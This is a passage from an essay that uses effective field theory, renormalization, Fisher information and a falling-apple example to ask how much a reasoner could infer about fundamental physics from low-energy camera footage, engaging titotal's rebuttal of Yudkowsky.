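Laser spectroscopists have measured hydrogen's sharpest transition to about 10 hertz, so they can detect a shift of 5 kilohertz, but identifying its cause is harder. The muon loop acts only when the electron is very close to the proton, and its effect falls as 1/n³. The effect of the proton's finite size also falls as 1/n³ and applies to the same states, though it raises the levels instead of lowering them. An observer who had never heard of muons and had only the spectrum of ordinary hydrogen would attribute the combined shift to the proton's size. They would infer a radius of about 0.8395 femtometres instead of 0.8414, an error of 0.2%, and all their predictions for ordinary hydrogen would still be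 correct at this level of approximation.

Loops of this kind have a much more visible effect in muonic hydrogen, where a muon replaces the electron and orbits about 200 times closer to the proton. According to *Theory of Light Hydrogenlike Atoms*, electron loops cause by far the largest part of this atom's Lamb shift, a splitting between two energy levels that would otherwise nearly coincide. But a muon lives for only two millionths of a second, so physicists have to produce muons with an accelerator and measure the atoms before the muons decay.

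### Averaging out short wavelengths

The decoupling theorem starts from a known heavy particle. The renormalization group gives a more general account that doesn't require knowing what exists at high energies.

The method comes partly from the study of magnets. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, each point of a grid has a spin that is either up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to align. As Manohar recounts in the 1996 lectures, Leo Kadanoff proposed replacing each block of four spins with their average. The new grid has a quarter as many spins and twice the spacing, and one can work out how its spins influence each other. But these interactions become more complicated with each round of averaging. Kenneth Wilson made the method practical by averaging over waves instead of blocks.

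In Wilson's version, the theory describes a field as a sum of waves with momenta up to a cutoff, Λ. One step then goes as follows:

1. Average over the waves with momenta between Λ/s and Λ, where s is a number greater than 1. What remains is a theory of the longer waves, with altered constants and usually some new terms.
2. Measure lengths in units s times as large, x = s x′, which moves the cutoff back to Λ.
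3. Rescale the field so that its first term looks the same as before, and compare the other constants with their old values.

Take a single field φ in four-dimensional spacetime, with the terms

½(∂φ)² + ½m²φ² + (λ/4!)φ⁴ + (λ₆/6!)φ⁶

where ∂φ stands for the field's rate of change in space and time. Ignore the averaging for a moment. The theory adds up these terms over all of spacetime, so the change of units contributes a factor of s⁴. In the first term, the two derivatives contribute s⁻². To cancel the remaining s², the field has to become φ = φ′/s. Each power of φ in the other terms then contributes another 1/s. The mass term ends up with s⁴ × s⁻² = s², the φ⁴ term with s⁴ × s⁻⁴ = 1, and the φ⁶ term with s⁴ × s⁻⁶ = s⁻².

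Physicists call a term relevant if it grows, marginal if it stays the same and irrelevant if it shrinks. Counting dimensions is enough to classify a term. In units of mass, φ and each derivative have dimension 1, while a fermion field has dimension 3/2. A term whose fields and derivatives have total dimension Δ scales as s^(4−Δ). Fermi's interaction has four fermion fields, so Δ is 6 and its effect shrinks as 1/s², as in the expansion of W exchange.

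| Term | Δ | Factor | Kind | From 80 GeV to 1 GeV (s = 80) | From 80 GeV to 2 eV (s = 4 × 10¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ² | 2 | s² | relevant | 6,400 | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| φ⁴ | 4 | 1 | marginal | 1 | 1 |
| φ⁶, Fermi's interaction | 6 | s⁻² | irrelevant | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻²² |
| φ⁸ | 8 | s⁻⁴ | irrelevant | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ |

The averaging in the first step modifies these results, mostly by small amounts if the couplings are small. It changes the marginal coupling to

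λ′ ≈ λ − 3λ² ln s / (16π²)

for values of s that are not too large. Because the change is logarithmic, it is slow. If λ starts at 0.5 and the particle's mass is negligible, then after many small steps that together cover the 4 × 10¹⁰ in the last column, λ is still about 0.41. The averaging also adds a contribution proportional to Λ² to the mass term, which makes that term unusually sensitive to high energies. A low-energy observer nevertheless measures only the total mass.

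This changed how physicists think about renormalizable theories, which for a single field in four dimensions are those with no terms of dimension higher than 4. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, explain that until about 1970 physicists treated renormalizability as a requirement for an acceptable theory, and it seemed lucky that nature satisfied it. Wilson's work explained why it does. Nonrenormalizable terms may well exist at high energies, but their effects weaken at larger distance scales, so almost any theory looks renormalizable at a large enough scale.

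Low-energy laws would look short even if the high-energy laws were very complicated, because the complications are mostly irrelevant terms. This seems to weaken the bit-counting argument, whose advocates reason that the laws of physics are short and that the images contain more than enough bits to single them out. A reasoner that found a compact description of its footage would have learned little about whether the high-energy laws are also compact.

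### Why different theories look the same

When Wilson's step is repeated many times, theories with different irrelevant terms approach the same long-distance behaviour, provided that their relevant and marginal terms match. Physicists call this universality. The standard example is a fluid near its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, and a magnet with one preferred axis near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. The density difference between liquid and vapour and the strength of the magnet both shrink as roughly the 0.326th power of the difference from the critical temperature. Someone who knew only this exponent could not tell whether it came from a fluid or a magnet. Butterfield and Bouatta identify universality with what philosophers call multiple realizability, meaning that different underlying systems can produce the same higher-level behaviour.

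More precise measurements do not always reveal more about the microscopic physics. In the Josephson effect, a constant voltage across a junction between two superconductors produces an alternating current with a frequency of 483.6 gigahertz per millivolt. Burgess notes that the theory physicists used to predict this effect ignores most of the forces between electrons and is often accurate only to within several percent, yet the predicted frequency is accurate to parts per million or better. This is because the frequency depends only on which symmetry the superconductor breaks. Any other theory with the same broken symmetry predicts the same frequency, so measuring it to more decimal places gives a better value for the constants of nature but no information about how the electrons pair up.

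The same ambiguity arises in particle physics. Suppose that several heavy particles, with couplings g₁, g₂ and so on, carry a force between them. Then the first two terms that an observer could measure are

g₁²/M₁² + g₂²/M₂² + …  and  g₁²/M₁⁴ + g₂²/M₂⁴ + …

Because each measured term gives only one equation and each additional particle adds two unknowns, no finite number of measured terms can show how many particles there are unless the observer assumes an upper limit on that number.

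The alternatives can also differ in kind, as *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* illustrates with the decay of a Higgs boson into two photons. Unknown heavy fermions could contribute to the decay, and so could a set of strongly interacting particles whose effects nobody knows how to calculate, or a substructure inside the Higgs boson. At low energies, each would produce the same list of possible terms with different coefficients. In *Higgs Effective Field Theories*, Krause (2016) fitted coefficients of this kind to Higgs boson data that the Large Hadron Collider had collected from 2010 to 2013. The fit, which had six free parameters, agreed with the Standard Model to within uncertainties of about ten percent. Although the collider had reached energies of 8,000 GeV, its Higgs data still left room for many kinds of new physics.

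An effective theory may not even include the constituents of the particles it describes. In 1966 Steven Weinberg calculated how pions scatter off each other at low energies. Pions consist of quarks held together by gluons, but as Manohar points out, Weinberg's calculation needed no knowledge of quarks, gluons or the theory that describes them. This makes the scattering easier to predict, but it also makes slow pions a poor place to look for evidence of quarks.

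Manohar's 1996 lectures come closest to stating what this means for inference. Manohar calls it unfortunate that low-energy measurements cannot provide information about high-energy interactions, but adds that this is "not quite true". High-energy physics leaves traces in the symmetries of the low-energy theory and in small corrections that very precise experiments can detect. For example, two electrons never occupy the same quantum state. Quantum mechanics without relativity would work equally well if they could, and the prohibition follows only when quantum mechanics is combined with relativity. This property of ordinary matter is a clue to a general principle of deeper physics, but it does not identify any particular heavy particle.

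### Weinberg's folk theorem

Effective theories would be useful even if the world did not consist of quantum fields at the shortest distances. Weinberg, in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, a talk from 1996, argues that any quantum theory will very probably look like a quantum field theory at sufficiently low energies if it satisfies two further conditions there. One is Lorentz invariance, the requirement of special relativity that the laws be the same for all observers who move at constant velocity relative to each other. The other is cluster decomposition, which means that distant experiments give uncorrelated results. (In a later talk, *On the Development of Effective Field Theory* (2021), Weinberg makes an exception for experiments that someone has deliberately entangled.)

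Weinberg calls this a folk theorem. *The "Folk Theorem" on Effective Field Theory* (2017) repeats an earlier version of it, in which a physicist chooses the symmetries and then writes down a Lagrangian, the expression that lists a theory's fields and interactions, with every term the symmetries allow. Calculations with this Lagrangian, to any given order, then produce the most general scattering behaviour consistent with the symmetries and a few basic principles.

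There is no rigorous proof, and Weinberg's talk lists several weaknesses. The argument relies on expansions in small couplings, and it concerns particles that scatter and fly apart, so it does not cover strongly curved spacetime or hot matter in which particles keep colliding. String theory is a counterexample to the stronger claim that the three principles lead only to quantum field theory at all energies. But string theory looks like a quantum field theory at low energies, and Weinberg knew of no counterexample to the weaker claim that any theory satisfying the principles does too.

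Wilson and Weinberg arrived at effective theories by different routes. According to *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (Rivat 2026), a history of Weinberg's early work, Wilson saw an effective theory as a coarse-grained approximation to a more fundamental one, while Weinberg saw it as the fullest expression of a set of symmetry principles, whatever lay beneath it. An observer confined to low energies is in Weinberg's position, since they have no fundamental theory to coarse-grain.

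By the folk theorem, an ideal reasoner with grounds to accept quantum mechanics, Lorentz invariance and cluster decomposition could infer the general form of low-energy physics without seeing a particle collision. This would eliminate a vast number of hypotheses, but it would not reveal which fields exist or how strongly they interact, because the theorem applies to any choice of these. In the 2021 talk, Weinberg remarks that quantum field theory has no content beyond the principles on which it rests. Confirming quantum field theory at low energies would therefore not show that the world consists of fields at the deepest level, or rule out strings.

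The theorem also adds to the problem raised by Penco's example, that a preference for simple theories can lead a reasoner away from the truth. Weinberg insists that someone using an effective theory may not make "any assumption of simplicity about the Lagrangian" and must include every term that the symmetries permit, even those too small to detect. Weinberg applies this even to gravity and sees no reason to think that Einstein's equations are complete, since further terms would have no visible effect far below the Planck energy. Solomonoff induction would leave those terms out, and low-energy footage would provide no reason to add them.

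## How much information survives coarse observation

Someone who accepts the whole theory of decoupling can still reply, with Yudkowsky, that even the faintest correlation between a bit and a feature of the world counts as evidence. Whether this helps an ideal reasoner depends on whether coarse observation destroys the information about small scales or only makes it hard to read, and it can do either. More data of the same kind can bring out information that is merely hard to read, and we can calculate how much data that takes, but it cannot restore information that the recording destroyed.

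### What the recording did not keep

Let X be a fact about the world, such as the mass of a heavy particle. Let Y be the light that reaches a camera and Z the file that the camera stores. If the file depends on X only through the light, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that observing one quantity provides about another. Any analysis of the file, even one with unlimited computing power, adds another link to the chain, so its result cannot contain more information about X than the file does. A reasoner can still add knowledge from elsewhere through its prior.

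Many cameras round the brightness of each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255. If one theory predicts a brightness of 100.3000 and another predicts 100.3001, a pixel without noise reads 100 under both, and a billion frames distinguish the theories no better than one. With random noise of about one level, the readings scatter across nearby values such as 99, 100 and 101, and the second theory makes the higher values very slightly more common. The average of enough readings would then reveal the difference. Real cameras are noisy, so the practical question is usually how many readings are needed.

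### Fisher information

Statisticians answer this with Fisher information, which measures how sharply data respond to a change in a parameter. For a parameter θ and possible data x,

F(θ) = Σ P(x|θ) × (∂ log P(x|θ) / ∂θ)²

where P(x|θ) is the probability of x given θ and the sum covers all possible data. If changing θ leaves every probability the same, F is zero. The Cramér–Rao bound turns F into a limit on precision: an unbiased estimate of θ from N independent observations has a standard error of at least 1/√(NF). When readings scatter around θ with Gaussian noise of size σ, F is 1/σ², and the plain average already reaches the bound. For that problem, an ideal reasoner could get no more from the readings than anyone with a pocket calculator.

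With several parameters, F becomes a matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about one combination of parameters, and the amount of data needed to measure that combination to a given precision is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. If two parameters can change together so that their effects cancel, the eigenvalue for that change is zero, and no amount of data can detect it. For example, Fermi's constant depends on the W boson's coupling and mass only through their ratio, so measuring it can't determine either one separately.

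Fisher information is well suited to coarse observation. Bény (2015) notes in *Coarse-grained distinguishability of field interactions* that it is the only measure of its kind for the distance between classical probability distributions that can never grow when one discards detail.

### Particles hopping on a line

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) calculated how Fisher information changes as observation becomes coarser. In their first model, all the particles start at one site in a row of sites. In each time step, a particle either stays put or hops up to three sites left or right. Seven parameters give the probabilities of these seven moves, each set to 1/7 in the calculation. An observer then measures the number of particles at every site, with the same error everywhere.

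After one step, the density at each site simply equals one of the parameters. All seven eigenvalues are therefore 1, and every parameter is equally easy to measure. Within seven steps, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The supplement to the paper gives the pattern at late times:

λₙ ~ t² × (Dt/N²)^(−n−1/2)

Here t is the number of steps, D measures how fast the cloud of particles spreads, N is the longest hop, and n counts the eigenvalues from zero.

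| n | What the combination of parameters changes | Eigenvalue varies as | Information after waiting 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Total number of particles | t^(3/2) | 1,000 times more |
| 1 | Drift of the whole cloud | t^(1/2) | 10 times more |
| 2 | Rate of spreading | t^(−1/2) | 10 times less |
| 3 | Lopsidedness of the cloud | t^(−3/2) | 1,000 times less |
| 4 | Weight of its tails | t^(−5/2) | 100,000 times less |

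The first three rows contain the quantities in the ordinary diffusion equation, which physicists knew long before they could observe molecular motion. Machta and colleagues conclude that physicists cannot infer the bond angle of a water molecule from a measurement of diffusion and do not need the angle to predict diffusion.

Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, illustrate the same loss in two dimensions. One set of particles takes random steps drawn from a triangle and another takes steps drawn from a square, with the shapes matched so that neither cloud drifts and both spread equally fast. The clouds are easy to tell apart after one step, but after several steps both are close to the same Gaussian distribution.

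### Thinning out a magnet

In the hopping model, the fine detail averages away. Near a magnet's critical temperature, fluctuations remain large at every scale, so it is less obvious what a coarse observer would miss. Machta and colleagues' second model is an Ising magnet of 64 by 64 spins at this temperature, with 13 parameters that describe an applied magnetic field and the couplings between each spin and its near neighbours. The researchers simulated the magnet and then repeatedly thinned out the data, each time keeping every other spin in a chessboard pattern. At each stage they asked how well the remaining spins would determine the original 13 parameters.

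Two combinations hardly suffered. These correspond to the applied field and the distance from the critical temperature, the two relevant parameters of the renormalization group. The information about the others fell by a roughly constant factor at each thinning. In the supplement, the law for these is

λᵢ ~ A × b^(n(2yᵢ − d))

where A is the size of the system, b is the factor by which each thinning increases the spacing (here √2), n is the number of thinnings, and d is the number of dimensions (here 2). The exponent yᵢ is the one from the renormalization group, in which an effect scales as b^yᵢ at each step. The law has a simple explanation. Fisher information depends on the square of an effect, which gives 2yᵢ, and on the number of data points, which gives −d. For a combination with y = −2, each thinning divides the information by 8. After six thinnings, 64 of the 4,096 spins are left,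 and the information about that combination has fallen by a factor of about 260,000.

The exact exponents are less certain than the law. The 2013 supplement matches the simulation to exponents of 0, −2 and −4. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021), a review with some of the same authors, gives 0, −1 and −2 for the same results.

Machta and colleagues also compared these models with others from outside physics, including a network of reactions in a cell. They plotted each model's eigenvalues relative to its largest, down to an arbitrary cutoff of one ten-billionth. Measuring a combination at that cutoff takes about 10¹⁰ times as much data as measuring the most important one. Quinn and colleagues discuss a toy model in which 26 quantities decay at different rates and an observer measures only their average, at 26 times, with an error of 0.1 each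 time. The model's smallest eigenvalue is about 10⁻⁵⁰, so measuring the corresponding combination would take about 10⁵⁰ repetitions, whereas the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

These spreads depend partly on the choice of units. Transtrum and colleagues point out that changing a parameter's units from hertz to kilohertz changes the eigenvalues without changing any predictions. It is more meaningful to track how the information about a fixed set of parameters changes as the data become coarser. The hierarchy also depends on how the system is observed. It is weak in the hopping model when the observer can see single steps, and in the magnet when the observer can see all the spins. Machta and colleagues expect no hierarchy in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time.

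### The price of a small effect

Suppose that an effect shifts a reading by ε and that each reading has independent random noise of size σ. The average of N readings has an error of σ/√N. The effect stands out once this error is smaller than ε, which requires about

N ≈ (σ/ε)²

readings. An effect a thousand times smaller than the noise takes about a million readings to see, and one ten times smaller again takes a hundred million.

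The rule is a special case of a more general one. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) restates the result that the number of samples needed to tell two probability distributions apart, with less than a one in ten chance of error, is about one over the square of the Hellinger distance between them. For two Gaussians that differ by a small shift ε, the squared distance is proportional to (ε/σ)². Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra samples, because the number needed grows only as the logarithm of one over the permitted error, according to *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026).

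We can measure in bits how much evidence an ideal reasoner needs to overcome an initial preference for one theory. Balasubramanian, Heckman and Maloney (2014), in *Relative Entropy and Proximity of Quantum Field Theories*, use the relative entropy, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. After N independent measurements, the probability that the wrong theory would have produced the data falls roughly as exp(−N × relative entropy). For a small shift ε in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the relative entropy is ½(ε/σ)², so each reading supplies on average about 0.72 × (ε/σ)² bits of evidence. A colour value in a video file takes up eight bits, but if the effect is a thousandth of the noise, the value carries less than a millionth of a bit about the effect. To overcome a prior disadvantage of 500 bits, the reasoner needs about 700 × (σ/ε)² readings.

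Decoupling makes the relative size ε of a heavy particle's effect a power of the small ratio E/M, where E is the energy of the observation and M is the particle's mass. The number of readings needed to detect the effect grows as 1/ε², so an effect of size (E/M)² requires a number proportional to (M/E)⁴. Doubling the particle's mass multiplies that number by 16, while raising the energy of the observation tenfold divides it by 10,000. For visible light and the W boson, (E/M)² is about 6 × 10⁻²². Even on the very generous assumption that W bosons change the brightness of every pixel by that fraction, a camera would have to record about 3 × 10³⁸ colour values to detect the change, given a brightness of 100 levels and noise of one level. A high-definition camera records about 190 million values per second, so this would take more than three trillion times the age of the universe.

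Larger effects can be detected with a feasible amount of data. Three high-definition frames contain about 19 million colour values. If an effect shifted all of them in the same known way, and their noise were independent, a reasoner could detect a shift of about 1/4,300 of the noise in each value, which is far smaller than a person could see.

### Errors that do not average out

Independent noise is a favourable assumption. The pixels of a camera share a lens, a sensor whose temperature drifts, and software that adjusts and compresses the picture. If every reading contains the same unknown error of size τ, the variance of the average is

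σ²/N + τ²

More readings shrink the first term but not the second, so the reasoner cannot detect a constant shift much smaller than τ, no matter how long the footage is.

Even a very weak correlation between errors limits how much averaging can help. If the errors in each pair of readings have a correlation of one in a million, no number of readings is more informative than a million independent ones, and the error of the average never falls below a thousandth of σ. Three minutes of high-definition video contain 34 billion colour values. If their noise were independent, their average would be accurate to about five millionths of σ, some 180 times better than that limit.

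A clever reasoner can correct for some shared errors. It can model the lens and estimate its distortion from the footage, provided that the distortion leaves a different pattern from the effect the reasoner is looking for. If the patterns are the same, the reasoner has to learn the size of the error from another source. Robust hypothesis testing, which *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* traces to Peter Huber, formalizes this problem. Each theory comes with a set of distributions that might be true if the assumptions are slightly off, and a test has to work for the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. If the sets overlap, the same distribution is possible under both theories, so no test can work in every case.

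Experimenters cancel shared errors by changing what they want to measure while leaving the apparatus alone, for example by switching a magnetic field on and off, and then subtracting one reading from the other. Someone given a few frames cannot do this unless the scene happens to contain a suitable comparison.

### What coarse-graining discards

The work on hopping and magnets relied partly on simulation, but Raju, Machta and Sethna (2018) derived the pattern analytically in *Information loss under coarse-graining*. They showed that coarse-graining preserves information about relevant parameters and reduces information about irrelevant ones at a rate set by their exponents. In their example, an observer records the position of a drifting particle only at every hundredth step. The observer can estimate the average drift as well as before, because the estimate depends only on where the particle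 starts and ends. Information about the size of the random steps falls by a factor of 100, and information about the lopsidedness of their distribution falls by a factor of 10,000.

The derivation covers only classical systems and assumes that the parameters change linearly under coarse-graining. For quantum fields, the closest result comes from Balasubramanian and colleagues, who treat each field theory as a probability distribution over all possible configurations of the field. When a term of dimension Δ is added to a four-dimensional theory that looks the same at all scales, the part of the relative entropy that does not depend on the cutoff varies as ℓ^(2(4−Δ)), where ℓ is the largest length in the system. For a term like Fermi's interaction, with Δ = 6, this is 1/ℓ⁴, which matches the fourth power found above. An observer who could read the field at every point of a fine lattice would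 get much more information, because the total would grow with the volume, even for irrelevant terms. But this is a calculation in statistical field theory, with time treated as another direction in space, and Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that the part independent of the cutoff is hard to interpret physically.

A camera has limited resolution in brightness as well as in space. In Bény's calculation for a quantum field, which includes both limits, poor resolution of the field's value hides terms with high powers of the field, just as poor spatial resolution hides short waves. When the resolution is coarse compared with ħ, the various quantum versions of Fisher information agree with each other. At finer resolution, the classical results may not carry over. In *The renormalisation group via statistical inference*, Bény and Osborne (2014) report preliminary calculations that match Wilson's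 classification of terms in the classical case but may differ from it in important ways in the quantum case.

Other researchers measure the loss without singling out any parameter. *Information loss in effective field theory* (2018) uses the von Neumann entropy, a quantum measure of uncertainty, for what disappears when one averages over high-energy parts of a system. Mori and Nagasawa (2026), in *Informational and algebraic renormalization group*, define a "relative entropy of coarse graining". They keep the low-energy part of a quantum state, replace the high-energy part with a fixed guess, and calculate the relative entropy between the original state and this reconstruction. For two successive steps of coarse-graining,

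total loss = loss in the first step + further loss in the second

and since neither term can be negative, the loss never decreases. The proof applies to finite systems and requires the steps to be compatible, so that doing the fine one and then the coarse one gives the same result as doing the coarse one alone.

The result of Mori and Nagasawa fits the data-processing inequality, but it concerns the state of a system, not the laws that govern it. Someone who discards most of a magnet's spins loses almost all information about how those spins were pointing but can still measure the temperature well. An earlier paper, *Information theory and renormalization group flows* (2009), cautions that relative entropy falls under any kind of coarse-graining, partly just because fewer variables remain, so a fall in the total is little help in identifying which physics has become invisible. Identifying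 it requires following particular parameters, as the Fisher calculations do.

### Whether any tiny correlation is usable

Yudkowsky's reply holds when the noise is random and independent. With enough readings, a reasoner can then detect any effect that changes the probabilities at all, and the number of readings needed grows only as a power of the scale ratio. Once a reasoner uses its data perfectly, more intelligence does not reduce that number. A larger effect, less noise or a higher energy does, and all three depend on the choice of what to observe. The reply fails where a noiseless recording has rounded the effect away, where two causes produce the same pattern, and where an error shared across readings imitates the effect. More footage of the same kind does not help in these cases, though a reasoner rewarded only for predicting the next frame would lose nothing by ignoring the effect.

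Applying the findings about magnets to particle physics relies partly on analogy. Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, argues that building an effective field theory is the same kind of compression as simplifying a model with many parameters, because in both a few combinations of parameters dominate the predictions. But methods that find these combinations start from the detailed model, which an observer of low-energy data does not have. In the magnet, however, the coarse observer could still measure the field and the temperature almost as well as someone who saw every spin. If a law of nature acts on large scales in the same way, a coarse picture may record it well, and an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from a few frames.

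## What a falling apple shows about gravity and relativity

Anyone can see the effect of gravity when an apple falls. But many other laws would make an apple fall in the same way, and most of titotal's 2023 rebuttal of Yudkowsky is about how a machine could tell them apart. The rebuttal largely succeeds against titotal's strong reading of Yudkowsky, in which three video frames of a falling apple put Newton's law near the top of the machine's list of candidate laws. It is much less effective against the weaker claim that general relativity would be somewhere on the list.

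### What two or three frames can show

titotal concedes that the first few frames reveal a lot. Suppose that the apple turns slightly between two frames. The machine can find a patch of similar colour values in both and notice that points near the middle of the patch have moved further than points near its edge. Some details have vanished at one edge, and new ones have appeared at the other. Nothing outside the patch behaves like this. A solid object rotating in three dimensions explains all of it at once. (A reader replied that one frame might be enough, because the shading already reveals the apple's shape.) A third frame reveals the acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, and titotal asks what frame 21 could add to the first 20.

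Yudkowsky's bent blade of grass is less informative. If we treat the blade as a thin, uniform strip that sticks out sideways and sags a little under its own weight, then

sag / length = (3/2) × (ρg/E) × (length³ / thickness²)

where ρ is the density of the grass, E its stiffness and g the acceleration due to gravity. A photograph shows the shape of the blade, so at best it gives the combination ρg/E. Dense, floppy grass in weak gravity would look the same as light, stiff grass in strong gravity. titotal makes this point without the formula, adding that the stiffness depends on structures inside the plant's cells that no webcam can see.

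### What else could make an apple fall

Newton's law says that two masses attract each other with a force Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. The machine would have to watch two objects in the frame pull on each other to see this attraction directly. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would accelerate each apple at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small. Alone in empty space, the apples would take a little over a day to meet. In the half second an apple takes to fall a metre, each would move about 3 picometres towards the other, which is about a fortieth of the width of a hydrogen atom.

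A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help, because two apples side by side change the flow of air around them and may drift together for that reason alone. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and titotal remarks that nobody does such an experiment by accident.

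What the machine would actually see is two apples falling side by side at the same rate, with no visible pull between them. titotal argues that, to someone who has never heard of the Earth, this is evidence against Newtonian gravity. Several other explanations seem simpler:

- The camera is on a spaceship that accelerates at a constant rate.
- The ground exerts the same force on everything above it.
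- Objects carry some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Objects just accelerate unless something stops them.

Newton's explanation requires an object outside the frame that is some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in it and has its centre millions of times further away. One reader answered that any sensible reasoner would imagine a world beyond the edge of the picture, and that planets are not a strange idea to anyone who has thought of masses attracting each other. This is a good reason to consider Newton's law, but not to prefer it to its rivals. Even a reasoner that assumed masses attract would have to choose between 1/r², 1/r³ and other formulas. An inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly covers a sphere whose area grows as r², but three frames give no evidence that the force varies with distance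 at all.

The accelerating spaceship competes with Newton's explanation but hardly with Einstein's, because according to general relativity nobody in a small enough region can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Einstein started from the fact that all objects fall at the same rate. Over a larger region, gravity can be distinguished from acceleration because it varies from place to place. On Earth, two apples dropped side by side, half a metre apart, both fall towards the planet's centre, so they end up about 80 nanometres closer together after falling a metre. In a spaceship they would stay the same distance apart. The convergence is a sign of spacetime curvature, unlike the constant acceleration that everyone notices.

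### A one-metre drop

To estimate how much footage it would take to detect such differences, suppose an apple falls one metre from rest, which takes 0.45 seconds or about 14 frames. Suppose also that the reasoner can locate the apple to within 10 micrometres in each frame, which is about a hundredth of a pixel if the metre fills the height of a high-definition picture. That precision is optimistic but not absurd, because the apple's outline crosses many pixels.

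The Earth's gravity is slightly stronger at the bottom of the drop than at the top:

change in g / g = 2 × (height of drop) / (radius of the Earth) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

By the end of the fall, this has moved the apple by an extra 52 nanometres. But the reasoner has to estimate the apple's starting height, starting speed and average acceleration from the same frames, and slightly different estimates would account for most of the 52 nanometres. The remainder is typically about 2 nanometres per frame.

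Relativistic corrections are of order v²/c², which reaches 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the bottom of the drop. They shift the apple by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. The rule that detecting an effect of size ε in noise of size σ takes about (σ/ε)² readings gives the following:

| Effect | Shift at the end of the drop | Typical shift left after fitting | Frames needed | Filming time at 30 frames per second |
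|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity increases on the way down | 5 × 10⁻⁸ m | 2 × 10⁻⁹ m | 2.4 × 10⁷ | 9 days |
| Relativistic correction | 10⁻¹⁶ m | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 5 × 10²⁴ | 400,000 times the age of the universe |

The first row requires fewer than two million drops, which looks feasible, but the table assumes there is no air. At the end of the fall, drag reduces the apple's acceleration by nearly 2% and has left it almost 3 millimetres behind where it would be in a vacuum. That is about 50,000 times the shift the reasoner is looking for.

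Worse, drag produces a shift of the same form. Drag grows as the square of the speed, and for a falling apple that square is proportional to the distance fallen. The increase in gravity and the relativistic correction are also proportional to the distance fallen. To a good approximation, all three therefore shift the apple by an amount that grows as the fourth power of the time, and no amount of footage of the same drop can separate them. To detect the increase in gravity, the reasoner would have to know the drag to about one part in 50,000. To detect the relativistic correction, it would also have to know the increase in gravity to about two parts in a billion, which means knowing the Earth's radius to about a centimetre. An experimenter would pump out the air, but a reasoner with only the footage could at best compare objects of different sizes and weights, on which drag acts differently.

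Measuring the increase in gravity would still not establish the inverse-square law. To first order, a force that falls as 1/rⁿ changes over the drop by a fraction equal to n times the height of the drop divided by the distance to the centre. An inverse-square force from a point 6,400 km below therefore gives the same first-order change as an inverse-cube force from a point 9,600 km below. Distinguishing them would require measuring the next term in the expansion, which is less than one part in 10¹³.

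The footage has no scale either, because a camera records angles rather than distances. If we ignore the air, a one-metre drop filmed at 30 frames per second looks the same as a four-metre drop filmed at 15 frames per second, provided the second apple is four times as large and four times as far from the camera. To compare the apple's speed with the speed of light, the reasoner would need both speeds in the same units. But light crosses a one-metre scene in about 3 nanoseconds, roughly a ten-millionth of the interval between frames at 30 frames per second.

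Astronomers could detect relativistic gravity in Mercury's orbit because the effect accumulates from one orbit to the next. The orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives the figure as 38). titotal concludes that general relativity can't be inferred from the video unless it happens to show astronomical data in the background.

### Pictures of apples that never fell

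Near the end of the rebuttal, titotal admits that both of the essay's sample pictures were computer-generated. The apple was made for an animated video, and the grass for a project in the 3D program Blender. The software used for each picture contained neither Newton's law of gravitation nor general relativity, so nobody could have derived those laws from the pictures.

The trick shows that a picture can look like an apple or grass whatever the law of gravity is. If readers accept a picture drawn by software that does not include the law, then what convinced them did not depend on the law. The trick shows less about an ideal reasoner, which could also examine the noise and optics and might notice that no lens had been involved.

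titotal also argues that the machine could never exclude the possibility that its whole world is a simulation. Programmers who wanted a falling apple would include only the simplest rule that does the job, and general relativity would be a waste of effort. Commenters objected that a simulation needs a world outside it, where somebody has seen apples and built computers, so the picture is still indirect evidence about that world. This is true, but a programmer who copies an apple copies its colour, its shading and the way it falls. For the law of gravity, the machine is left with the same evidence that it would have had from a real apple.

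### From a massless particle to Einstein's equations

The best reply to titotal comes from particle physics and hardly uses the apple. One reader of the rebuttal suggested that a machine that had already thought of quantum field theory would find general relativity a far more natural hypothesis than Newton's law. This argument is decades old. *A look inside Feynman's route to gravitation* (Di Mauro, Esposito and Naddeo, 2021) traces Richard Feynman's version to a 1957 conference, where he proposed, "Suppose Einstein never existed". *A Note on the Feynman Lectures on Gravitation* (Nakajima, 2025) recounts that in his lectures of 1962–63, Feynman imagined scientists on Venus who know field theory but not general relativity and have to work out a theory of gravity.

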